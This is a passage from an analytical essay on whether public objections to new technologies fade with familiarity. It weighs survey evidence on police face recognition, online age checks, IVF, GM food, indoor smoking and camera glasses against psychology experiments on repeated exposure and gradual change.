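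Other British surveys show that support and worry can coexist. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* found that in late 2024, 39% of people were concerned about police face recognition, although 91% saw benefits in it. Concern had risen since 2022/23 for every AI use that the survey tracked except driverless cars, five of the six in total. An Opinium poll in 2026 found that more than three in five Britons feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them (McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*), while 70% of Londoners supported police use (EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*). Face Int, the biometrics company that paid for that poll, would benefit if people concluded that they needed a more accurate system.

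Officials tend to cite public support. In June 2026 the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, justified bringing cameras to the West End partly by saying that about 80% of Londoners supported them (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). He did not mention that support was falling. The Met had also claimed that most residents of Lewisham, in south-east London, backed its cameras there, but its own assessment showed very little direct consultation with residents, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police challenged on claim LFR supported by 'majority of Lewisham residents'*.

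### Purpose, operator and trust

Familiarity may affect opinion about face recognition, but other influences are easier to see. In July 2019, before most people had encountered police face recognition, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commissioned YouGov to survey about 4,100 adults for *Beyond face value* (2019). 49% supported day-to-day police use with safeguards in place. But 67% opposed face recognition in schools and 61% opposed it on public transport, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. FE News reported that 77% were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers and 76% with employers using it in recruitment.

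Those differences depended on who would use the technology and what for. Many respondents also feared that surveillance would become normal, a worry that Hartzog and colleagues later developed into a theory.

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) has the clearest figures on trust. In January 2025, a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales were asked how far they supported or opposed "the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Overall, 64% were in favor, 11% were against, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who didn't trust them at all.

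Purpose seemed to matter less in that survey, though it used a lenient measure that counted anyone who thought a use was at least sometimes acceptable. By that measure, 88% accepted live face recognition to find suspects and 91% accepted it to find vulnerable people. Respondents were more willing to accept cameras at airports than on residential streets.

Few of them were judging from experience. Only 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use, and among those who had heard of it at all, 11% had seen or heard of it in their own area. So the 64% support isn't a good forecast of opinion after years of daily scanning.

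In Scotland, where police had not adopted live face recognition, 49% of survey respondents were comfortable with the idea and 48% uncomfortable, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. The 49% is far below London's figures, as one would expect if exposure increases acceptance. But I wouldn't put much weight on the gap, because the Scottish question lacked MOPAC's reassuring introduction, and Police Scotland itself said that a decision would need a formal consultation with recognized polling methods.

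Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed about 6,500 people online, with samples that resembled the internet-connected populations of China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The End of Anonymity?*, from Freie Universität Berlin, reports that 67% accepted face recognition in China, compared with 47% in the United States and 38% in Germany. Face recognition was also most widely used in China. But people there may hesitate to criticize a government technology in a survey, and they differ from Germans in many ways besides their exposure to it.

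*Under big brother's watchful eye* (2022), a follow-up study of the same four countries, examined what drives these opinions. Attitudes to privacy mattered in all four, while fear of terrorism mattered more in the United States than in some of the others (Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance*). Another survey, of more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States, found that Americans were more accepting of governments and companies tracking citizens but less trusting of the police (Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests*). Trust in one operator therefore does not necessarily carry over to another.

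### Age checks since July 2025

On July 25, 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act began to require pornography sites and other sites with material harmful to children to check users' ages. Sites can check age through a bank, a photo ID or an estimate from the user's face, among other methods. Within days, many people encountered such a check for the first time, and pollsters were ready to survey the public.

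YouGov (2025) surveyed 7,504 British adults the day before the age verification rules took effect and found that 80% supported them. The survey's introduction mentioned face-based estimates. Six days after the rules took effect, support was 69%, according to YouGov's *How have Britons reacted to age verification?*. Eight months later, YouGov found that support was 75%.

Part of this movement comes from the wording. The first poll asked about "pornography websites" and the next about websites that "may contain pornographic material", which could cover many more sites. In spring 2026, YouGov also tried a version of the question that described the requirement without mentioning the recent rules, and support was 79% instead of 75%. Since that change moved support by only four points, the initial 11-point fall was probably at least partly real. YouGov suggests that critical news coverage caused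 a brief dip. Habituation can't explain much of the recovery, because only 34% of people had encountered a check by spring.

Support was lower among people who had met a check, at 63%. If overall support was 75%, support among everyone else must have been about 81%. This 18-point gap may overstate the effect of experience, because men, especially young men, are both more likely to meet the checks and more likely to oppose them. Among men alone, YouGov's figures imply 57% support for those who had met a check and about 69% for those who hadn't. Some of this 12-point gap is probably due to age and to how often people visit sites with these checks. A panel study could settle whether meeting a check lowers support.

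People can also support a check but be unwilling to take it. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* found in August 2025 that 69% supported checks on platforms with harmful content, but only 14% would give proof of age to a pornography site. Many people got around the checks. In a later poll of 1,397 British pornography users, 45% had visited sites that didn't comply with the rules (Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026)). Easy evasion may reduce protest, because people have less reason to fight a rule they can avoid.

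Petitions give a different impression from polls. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the act, though 70% of adults supported it in a poll for the campaign group Clean Up The Internet. A petition against the Met's cameras had drawn fewer than 54,000 signatures in five years, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, though support for police face recognition was no higher than support for the act. An age check interrupts and annoys people who are already online, whereas most people scanned by a street camera walk by and hear nothing more about it.

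Two platforms popular with young people tested the public's patience further. The gaming platform Roblox announced compulsory age checks for chat, usually by a video scan of the face, and many users protested (Outlook Respawn's *Is Roblox Safe?*). Roblox enforced the rule worldwide in January 2026. A month later, its *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reported that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed a check, and cited this "rapid response" in support of the decision. But people who refused lost the ability to chat, so many may have complied reluctantly. The other 55% did not necessarily refuse, since some users don't chat and others may not have got around to the check.

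Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had more trouble. In 2025 it introduced face or ID checks for some users in Britain and Australia, and a customer-service breach that year affected 70,000 users, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Discord delays global age verification rollout to the second half of 2026*. In February 2026 it announced that checks would go global, but after a strong backlash it postponed them within weeks and admitted that it had "missed the mark" (The Star's *Discord pushes back global age verification rollout amid criticism, promises transparency* (2026)). The earlier checks had not made users in other countries indifferent, and the breach had given everyone a concrete reason to worry.

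Discord relaunched the checks in September 2026, under pressure from new laws and despite continued resistance (Killian (2026), *Discord Pushes Age Checks With AI Facial Scans Despite User Resistance*). Users whose age is in doubt can now prove it with a credit card or through an app store, without a face scan or ID, which addresses some of the earlier complaints (Telecompaper, *Discord rolls out age checks with new verification options*). Discord also says that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age, because it estimates their age group from information such as how long they have had their account and which servers they belong to. Most users therefore go through an age check that, like hidden pitch correction, is hard to notice.

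## Cases where objections lasted or came late

Auto-Tune, retouched portraits and fingerprint readers on phones are natural examples for anyone explaining why outrage fades, because much of the outrage about them did fade. Examples chosen for that outcome can't show how often outrage fades.

### The selection problem

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new technologies provoke protest. The protest fades in 40 cases, and in the other 60 it lasts or kills the product. Writers find the fading stories more striking, so they describe half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Readers then learn of 20 protests that faded and six that didn't. From these 26 cases, they will conclude that protest fades 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

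Real arguments also rely on selected examples. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* uses in vitro fertilization (IVF) to argue that fears of a new medical technology can fade. That is true, but one example doesn't show how often they fade, which a reader worried about gene editing would want to know. Products that protesters defeated, such as Walmart's smart shelf, are also easy to forget.

A better study would list every technology that drew protest in some past decade, perhaps from newspaper archives, and only then find out what became of each. No such study seems to exist. A few cases chosen for contrast are a poor substitute, but they show which outcomes are possible.

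| | Later accepted | Later rejected, or still rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud early protest** | IVF | Genetically modified food in Europe |
| **Little early protest** | Email spam filters | Smoking indoors |

Spam filters decide which messages reach a person, and few members of the public ever protested against them. There may be many more such cases, since historians rarely document a lack of protest.

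### In vitro fertilization

In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In a 1969 poll, more than half of American adults thought methods such as IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy were "against God's will", according to *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of a history of IVF by the journalist Robin Marantz Henig.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Within two weeks, Gallup had interviewed 2,684 American adults. It found that 60% favored IVF, 28% opposed it and 53% said they would use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child, as Kiefer (2003) reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*.

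The two polls asked different questions, though Weber describes them as the same poll repeated. The 1969 figure covers several methods, while Gallup asked only about IVF and gave people a reason for each answer (that it was "not natural", or that it would help childless couples). Opinion probably improved, but nobody can say by how much.

Habituation can't explain an improvement before August 1978, because there had been no IVF births to get used to. People had learned that the method could produce a healthy baby for a couple who badly wanted one. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that IVF is a bad precedent for the claim that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies", because the public approved of IVF at once. The center campaigns against such uses of genetics, but its account of the public's reaction in 1978 seems right.

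Early approval of IVF came with a large reservation. HEW, then the American health department, published a Harris poll of 1,501 women, taken the same month. While 85% thought IVF should be an option for couples who couldn't otherwise have children, 63% wanted it banned as standard practice until research had shown whether it made birth defects more likely. Only 24% wanted it available immediately.

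Experience with IVF then reduced much of the doubt about its safety. By 2003 more than a million babies had been born through it. In Australia, support for its use by infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Habituation may have contributed to that rise, but by then people also had good evidence that most of the children were healthy, and many knew a family that IVF had helped.

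Objections to destroying embryos created through IVF have lasted. In a May 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans said IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49% approved of destroying unused frozen embryos, according to Illinois Baptist. IVF commonly involves discarding embryos, so a question about IVF in general doesn't measure an objection that about half the population may share.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

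European support for genetically modified (GM) food fell as the subject became more familiar. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that support in the European Commission's EU-wide Eurobarometer surveys was 50% in 1996, 39% in 1999, 42% in 2002, 32% in 2005 and 26% in 2010. The EU gained members during those years, which affects the average, but support also fell within most of the older members. In Spain, which grows nearly all of Europe's GM maize, it fell from 66% to 35%.

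The decline may have begun earlier. *Revisiting GMOs* reports that 74% of Europeans in 1991 thought genetic engineering research on plants was worth encouraging. That question was about research, though, and people can support research on a crop they wouldn't eat.

Ichim nevertheless argues that Europeans have come to accept GM food and that the EU should relax its rules. The evidence is a different series of surveys, in which concern about GM ingredients rose from 63% in 2005 to 66% in 2010, then fell to 27% in 2019. By 2025 it was 25%, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025).

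Most of that fall comes from a change in the question. Faunalytics' *Special Eurobarometer* shows that the 66% combines people who were "very worried" or "fairly worried" about GM food. Respondents could say they were worried about every item on the list. In the newer surveys, they choose up to five topics that concern them most, from those they have heard of. With 15 topics and five choices, the average topic can't score more than 33%.

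Concern about antibiotics and hormones in meat gives a rough idea of how much difference the new question made. It fell from 70% in 2010 to 36% in 2025, although there is no obvious reason why people would have stopped caring. If the new question had reduced concern about GM food in the same proportion, the 2025 figure would be about 34% (66 × 36/70). The actual figure is 25%, so concern about GM food may really have declined relative to other worries, but by much less than the drop from 66% suggests.

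The mistake is easy to make. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) commissions the surveys, and its *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025) describes the latest one as building on those of 2010, 2019 and 2022. After the 2019 survey, EFSA remarked that Europeans seemed less concerned about GM organisms than before, as quoted in GMWatch's *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*.

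GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, has another explanation for any real decline in concern. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands around the end of the 1990s, and the EU requires labels on the rest, so Europeans rarely have to think about them. GMWatch compares this with lead in paint, which people worry about less because they believe it has gone. The comparison is unfair to GM food, since lead is poisonous and major scientific reviews have found no evidence that the GM foods on sale are less safe to eat than conventional ones. But its point about polls is good. Concern can fall because people have succeeded in avoiding something, and it may return if the thing does.

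Gene editing, a newer way of altering crops, may test this. GMWatch predicted that concern about it would grow as people found out about it. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of respondents who had heard of it rose from 22% to 37%, and the share who chose it as a top concern rose from 4% to 9%, though the 2025 question covered "new biotechnology" more broadly.

European opposition to GM food has clearly lasted, but it is a weak test of habituation because it prevented most of the exposure that might have reduced it. The United States is a slightly better test, because Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought GM food was worse for health than other food still rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. But most Americans had presumably been eating it without noticing, so they had little chance to get used to it.

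### Smoking indoors

By the middle of the twentieth century, Americans smoked in offices, restaurants, aircraft and hospitals, and few people protested. Indoor smoking later lost public acceptance despite this long familiarity, as the timeline shows.

| Year | Evidence of harm | Opinion and rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reports that smoking causes lung cancer in men who smoke | About half of adults say smoking should be allowed in fewer places |
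| 1972 | The Surgeon General first discusses the effects of smoke on non-smokers | Non-smokers' groups have begun to organize |
| 1975 | | 70% want smoking allowed in fewer places; Minnesota requires no-smoking areas in most public buildings |
| 1978 | | Nearly six in ten think smoking endangers non-smokers, according to a poll for the tobacco industry |
| 1981 | A large Japanese study finds that non-smoking wives of heavy smokers die of lung cancer about twice as often as wives of non-smokers | |
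| 1986–87 | The Surgeon General concludes that other people's smoke causes lung cancer | 17% want a total ban in restaurants |
| 1993 | The Environmental Protection Agency classes other people's smoke as a known human carcinogen | |
| 2005 | | 54% want a total ban in restaurants |

Most Americans already wanted more limits on smoking, and thought smoke dangerous to bystanders, before there was strong evidence that secondhand smoke caused cancer, so opinion did not simply follow the science. Many non-smokers had probably disliked the smell and the stinging eyes all along, but resigned themselves to both because complaining seemed rude or useless. Anyone who took their silence for acceptance would have been badly wrong about the next 30 years.

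The evidence seems to have mattered more for how strict a restriction people would support. In 1987 most people wanted separate sections in restaurants, and only 17% wanted a total ban. By 2005 support for a ban had risen to 54%, and it often rose further in places where a ban took effect. The decline in smoking accounts for only a small part of this increase. About 29% of adults smoked in 1987 and 21% in 2005. Even if everyone in that eight-point drop had switched from opposing a ban to supporting one, that would explain less than a quarter of the 37-point rise.

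Whether a case had "little early protest" depends on the starting date. King James I of England published an attack on tobacco in 1604, and more than a dozen American states banned the sale of cigarettes for a time around 1900. A history that began with these objections could describe smoking as a panic that faded, while one that began in 1950 could describe it as a familiar habit that people turned against. Social media feeds can also be described either way, because the early revolt against News Feed soon subsided and the lawsuits over addiction came almost two decades later.

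### Google Glass and later camera glasses

Google began selling Glass, a $1,500 headset with a camera and a small screen above one eye, to selected users in 2013. Bars and cinemas banned it, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) mentions several reported attacks on wearers and an April 2014 poll by the research firm Toluna in which 72% of the public supposedly "hated" Glass over privacy. Press reports at the time described the 72% more mildly, as not wanting to wear Glass because of privacy concerns. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. Privacy was only part of the reason. Glass was also expensive and odd-looking, and it did little that a phone didn't already do.

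Camera glasses have since sold well. When Snap released Spectacles in 2016, the Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, expected them to cause much less concern than Glass. It left open whether this would be for good moral reasons or because people were growing comfortable with being monitored. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica then released Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and, from 2023, an AI assistant. The companies had sold about two million pairs by early 2025, and they sold more than seven million pairs of Meta glasses during 2025.

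Those sales show that many people want to wear a camera, but not how bystanders feel about it, and the objections to Glass came largely from bystanders. People may also not notice the newer glasses, which look like ordinary Ray-Bans. A small light shows when the camera is recording, but in 2025 a hobbyist was offering to disable the light for about $60. Disguise may therefore partly explain the lack of outcry, as it did with hidden pitch correction.

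Objections have also continued. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of the Ray-Bans to the face-search site PimEyes and showed they could identify strangers on the street. Women have complained that men secretly filmed them with the glasses and posted the videos online. In February 2026, the judge in the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction warned that anyone who used such glasses to record in the courtroom would be in contempt.

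The most serious dispute is over face recognition. Google refused to allow face-recognition apps on Glass in 2013. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to add the feature to its glasses, and that an internal document had suggested launching it while the civil society groups likely to object were busy with other things. Whoever wrote the document evidently expected the public to care about the feature.

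People may also have changed their minds about what to object to. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Glass and described how people developed new meanings of privacy as they argued about it. They call this "morality in the making". For example, someone might always have thought of privacy in a café as not being overheard. After learning about Glass, they might ask whether they are also entitled not to be filmed by the person across the table, or they might decide that nobody in a café can expect any privacy.

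A change in people's idea of privacy is different from a shifting reference point, where people adjust to an intrusion that itself stays the same. If pollsters asked in 2013 and again in 2026 whether camera glasses threaten privacy, respondents could understand "privacy" differently each time, and their answers would then not be comparable even if the wording were identical.

Kudina and Verbeek hope that studying such discussions early could ease the problem of timing that Collingridge described. Before a product is in wide use, a regulator could at least learn which objections people are forming. But people who comment online about a new gadget are not a representative sample of the public, and a regulator can't tell from their discussions how many people hold a view or whether they will keep it.

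### What might make an objection last

These cases suggest several conditions under which an objection might last or grow. The practice may have victims whom people can see or imagine, like the waiter in a smoky restaurant. Evidence of harm may accumulate, as it did between 1972 and 1993. Organized opponents can keep pressing an issue when individuals would give up. Objecting is also easier if there is a good substitute, since shoppers can buy food without GM ingredients and smokers can step outside.

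None of the four conditions fits every case. IVF had organized opponents, including the Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups, and most people accepted it anyway. Opposition to GM food lasted without identifiable victims or accumulating evidence that the food was unsafe to eat. The availability of substitutes fits best. In the Harris poll, 57% of the women preferred adoption to IVF, but witnesses told HEW that the waiting lists for infants were very long.

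Usefulness may matter as much as any of these. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, compared seven uses of biotechnology and found that Europeans thought the less useful ones riskier and less morally acceptable. They favored genetically engineered medicines but were hostile to GM food. Gaskell concluded that usefulness was a precondition for support. However, people who dislike a technology for other reasons may then deny that it is useful.

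Three settled cases are too few to decide between these explanations. If a condition is unrelated to whether objections last, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it will still match all three outcomes one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Someone who tests ten such conditions should expect about one to match all three by luck. Researchers may also be tempted to decide whether a case had "organized opponents" or "a good substitute" after seeing how it turned out.

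Camera glasses are a fairer test of the four conditions because nobody knows the outcome yet. Women filmed without consent are visible victims, privacy groups already oppose the glasses, evidence of misuse is accumulating, and anyone who wants to take a picture can use a phone. All four conditions are met, so the objections should last. If strangers' glasses can recognize faces in ten years and hardly anybody minds, the conditions will have led to a wrong prediction.

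## Laboratory experiments on repetition and gradual change

Many other things changed while people were getting used to Auto-Tune and IVF, so the histories of these technologies can't isolate the effect of familiarity. Experimenters can isolate it by showing people the same thing once or many times, keeping everything else constant, and comparing the reactions. Their results give some support to the idea that repetition weakens objections, but the effects are small, and the best-known experiment on gradual change has failed to replicate.

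### Mere exposure

The oldest of these experiments tested whether people come to like something merely because they have seen it often. In a 1965 technical report, *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that they do. He published the best-known version of the work in 1968. English speakers looked at nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of men's faces. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, each item appeared 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. People then guessed whether a word or character meant something good or bad, or said how much they might like the man. They generally gave better ratings to items they had seen more often.

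In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined more than 200 experiments on repeated exposure and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings (0.26²).

A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises over the first exposures and later falls. This pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard, so it doesn't do much to explain why some listeners were tired of Auto-Tune by 2009. Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking. The Psychologist describes a team that expected people to like faces more after repeated viewing but found no effect.

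One explanation for the mere exposure effect is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for liking. Another is that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad follows. This is partly learning, since they find out that the thing did them no harm on those occasions.

Zajonc's experiments are a poor model for outrage because they used stimuli such as nonsense words, which few people have reason to object to. In 1972 Philip Brickman and colleagues found that repetition could make people dislike something more if they disliked it at first. Mere exposure might help explain why people warm to a synthetic voice, but it does not explain why objections to a police camera fade.

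### Repeated wrongdoing

Experiments on wrongdoing are more relevant because their participants start out disapproving. In *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022), the psychologist Daniel Effron showed people headlines about corporate misconduct, repeating some of the headlines, and asked them to rate how unethical the conduct was from 0 to 100. In two of the experiments, which had 1,261 participants in total, people rated misconduct about three points less unethical if they had already read about it.

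Those sessions were short, with only minutes between readings. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life. For 15 days they texted five headlines a day to 607 American adults and paid them a few cents per reply. Eight of the headlines were false reports of wrongdoing, each sent one, three, seven or 15 times. In one, a messaging app used its photo filters to build a face recognition database for the FBI and CIA. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these eight headlines and eight new ones. Different participants saw different headlines repeated, so the results don't depend on which stories were worse.

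On average, participants rated new wrongdoing 80.85 out of 100 for how unethical it was and repeated wrongdoing 79.40. The standardized effect, the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people, was 0.12. If the differences followed a normal curve, about 55% of people would have judged the repeated wrongdoing more leniently and 45% more harshly. In Effron's short sessions, the standardized effect was 0.25, which would mean a split of about 60 to 40.

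Repeated views kept lowering the rating, but each one had less effect than the one before. The researchers estimated that each doubling of the number of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points (0.80 × ln 2), so going from one view to 16 lowered it by about 2.2. If the same pattern continued, which nobody has tested, lowering a rating by 10 points would take more than 250,000 views. Repetition of this kind makes wrongdoing seem slightly less wrong, but it won't by itself make people approve of it.

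Pillai and colleagues attribute most of the effect to weakened emotion. People judge how wrong an act is partly by how angry it makes them, and each further reading makes them less angry, so the act seems less wrong. Participants reported less anger at the repeated headlines, which statistically accounted for 0.97 of the 1.43-point effect in the main model. Seeing the conduct as less unusual accounted for another 0.25 points.

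These figures can't prove that anger was the cause, because participants answered all the questions in the same survey. Someone could just as well have decided that the conduct wasn't so bad and then reported less anger. Weaker anger isn't necessarily habituation either, since people may have made excuses for the conduct because it was unpleasant to think about.

Repetition also made the false headlines more believable, with truth ratings of 51 out of 100, compared with 47 for new ones. This fits poorly with ITIF's account, in which people calm down because they discover that an alarm was false, since people here became a little calmer about stories they had become more inclined to believe.

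The effect seems to replicate. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers had results. It used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and again found that people condemned falsehoods less after seeing them repeatedly.

Outside an experiment, people often hear about a scandal from many sources, and they may infer that others are angry too. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, examined this in five experiments with 3,939 people. Repetition still reduced condemnation when the reports came from different sources. The paper's online supplement gives a reduction of 1.87 points among 1,003 people who saw reports from different news outlets, and 3.09 points among 807 who saw posts by different social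 media users. In another experiment, participants saw that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions, and repetition still dulled their feelings but no longer reduced their condemnation.

Outrage about AI mediation may therefore last longer where people can see that others share it. Facebook users could watch the protest groups grow in 2006, whereas people who walk past a police camera usually don't know what other passers-by think of it.

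### Gradual change

The theory that small privacy intrusions make large ones easier to introduce also depends on people accepting in steps what they would reject all at once. The experiment that seemed to show this most directly is no longer reliable evidence.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. Approving an estimate paid 4% of its value, so people earned more by approving higher ones. But there was a one in ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty for approving an estimate that was more than 10% wrong. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14.

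Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. According to the paper, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study of 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Even taken at face value, these results don't clearly show that people lowered their moral standards. In the second study, participants who had seen the gradual rise also made higher estimates of their own, $11.14 on average against $10.23, so they may have partly lost track of how much money was in the jar.

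Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about papers Francesca Gino co-wrote, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data. GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct. That case concerned other papers, and Gino has denied the allegations.

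Other experiments test whether people themselves behave worse when temptation grows slowly, and their results conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people cheated at double the rate when opportunities started small and grew. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than after they had committed minor corruption.

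Neither result shows what onlookers will accept. Small steps may still provoke less protest than one large change, if only because each step is less noticeable, but the support for this idea now comes mostly from reasoning and case histories.

### Why common things seem normal

In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe investigated how people decide what is normal. They asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of various everyday behaviors. The normal amount tended to fall between the other two. For television, people put the average at about four hours a day, the ideal at about two and a half, and the normal amount at about three.

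This suggests that a practice can come to seem more normal just by becoming more common, though people's ideals limit the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think the ideal number of face scans on a walk through town is zero, and that they give the average and the ideal equal weight when judging what is normal. If the average rises from zero to six, the number that seems normal rises from zero to three. People would still find six scans excessive, but they might no longer remark on two.

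People's ideal can also change. If they decide that some scanning is good because it catches criminals, the number of scans they consider normal will rise further, this time because they have changed their minds about the practice itself. Their answers about whether face scans are "normal" therefore reflect both what they see around them and what they want. Bear and Knobe's comparison doesn't show how quickly either changes as a practice spreads.

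### When clear cases become rare

Concern can also persist while a problem shrinks. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became much rarer partway through, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent.

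The researchers found the same pattern in social judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the mild faces to be threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. The groups were small, but the result appeared with several kinds of material.

People seem to judge each case against the ones they have recently seen. If bad cases become more common, people's standard loosens. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, for example, participants called fewer shades blue. If bad cases become rare, the standard tightens, which looks like the opposite of normalization, but the same process could produce both. In both cases, measured concern would change less than the harm does.

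Suppose that someone reviews 100 retouched advertisements a month for a regulator. The numbers are invented:

| | Clearly misleading | Borderline | Harmless | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new law | 50 | 30 | 20 | 56 (all clear cases, a fifth of borderline ones) |
| After, same standard | 6 | 60 | 34 | 18 (all clear cases, a fifth of borderline ones) |
| After, wider standard | 6 | 60 | 34 | 36 (all clear cases, half of borderline ones) |

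Clear cases have fallen by 88%, but the number of flagged advertisements has fallen by only 36% because the reviewer now applies a wider standard. The regulator could detect this change by mixing in some old advertisements and checking whether the reviewer flags more of them than before.

Concern would persist in this way only if borderline cases remained after the clear ones had gone, and if people saw enough cases to keep adjusting their standard. It would also be more likely to persist if nobody corrected them. When Wanyi Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task, people who were told after each answer whether it was right did not widen their idea of blue. The public seldom gets such feedback about AI mediation.

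A company would have to show that clear cases of harm had become rarer before it could use these findings to dismiss lasting complaints as the result of a wider public idea of harm. Use of AI in Britain has been growing, so a wider idea of harm is an unlikely explanation for the rise in concern about AI in welfare decisions. A wider standard isn't necessarily a mistake either, since people may be right to turn to lesser abuses once the worst have stopped.

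### Privacy compared with an earlier offer

In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (2018), Idris Adjerid, Eyal Peer and Alessandro Acquisti compared how a reference point and the actual risk influence how much personal information people decide to reveal. In their experiments, they varied both the level of privacy protection and how it compared with the level participants had encountered earlier. Two participants could therefore have the same protection, one after an improvement and the other after a cut.

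Both the actual level of protection and how it compared with the earlier level affected what people disclosed. But the actual level had less influence on real choices than on hypothetical ones, while the comparison had more.

An opinion survey is closer to the imagined choice than to a real one. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that they want strong protection, then give their data to a company whose terms are poor but slightly better than last year's. Surveys may therefore underestimate how much a shifting baseline affects people's behavior.

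A company can also create a favorable comparison by launching something very intrusive and then partly retreating. This may have helped Facebook in 2006, whether or not the company intended it. The new settings were an improvement on the News Feed it had launched three days earlier, but friends could still learn more without effort than they could in August, before the launch.

### Repeated exposure to AI-made work

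Experiments on AI-made work have mostly measured how people react to a single encounter with it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans describe 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 people judged creative writing. People rated the same writing about 6% lower on average when they believed AI had helped produce it, and the researchers found little that reliably removed this penalty.

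Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found a similar penalty in 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma*. People had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI for a task. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. This difference doesn't necessarily reflect familiarity, because people can like technology without having seen much AI-written work, and heavy users can dislike it.

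No published experiment seems to have settled whether the penalty shrinks with exposure. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to see the same AI messages with or without labels for several weeks, and measure the penalty in both groups at the start and end. They could practically do this by sending the messages to people's phones, as Pillai and colleagues did with headlines.

The researchers would also have to check whether people still noticed the labels. In the phone app experiment, students took more notice of a warning whose design kept changing. If the penalty for AI writing disappeared under a label that always looked the same and returned when the label changed, people would have stopped noticing the label without accepting the writing.

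Exposure may also teach people to recognize AI writing. In early 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people who often used AI for writing tasks to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong about only one article. These users had not necessarily become less accepting of AI writing, and newer models may be harder to spot. But people who recognize more AI writing have more occasions to object to it, so familiarity could increase complaints even if each instance bothered people less.

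### What the experiments leave out

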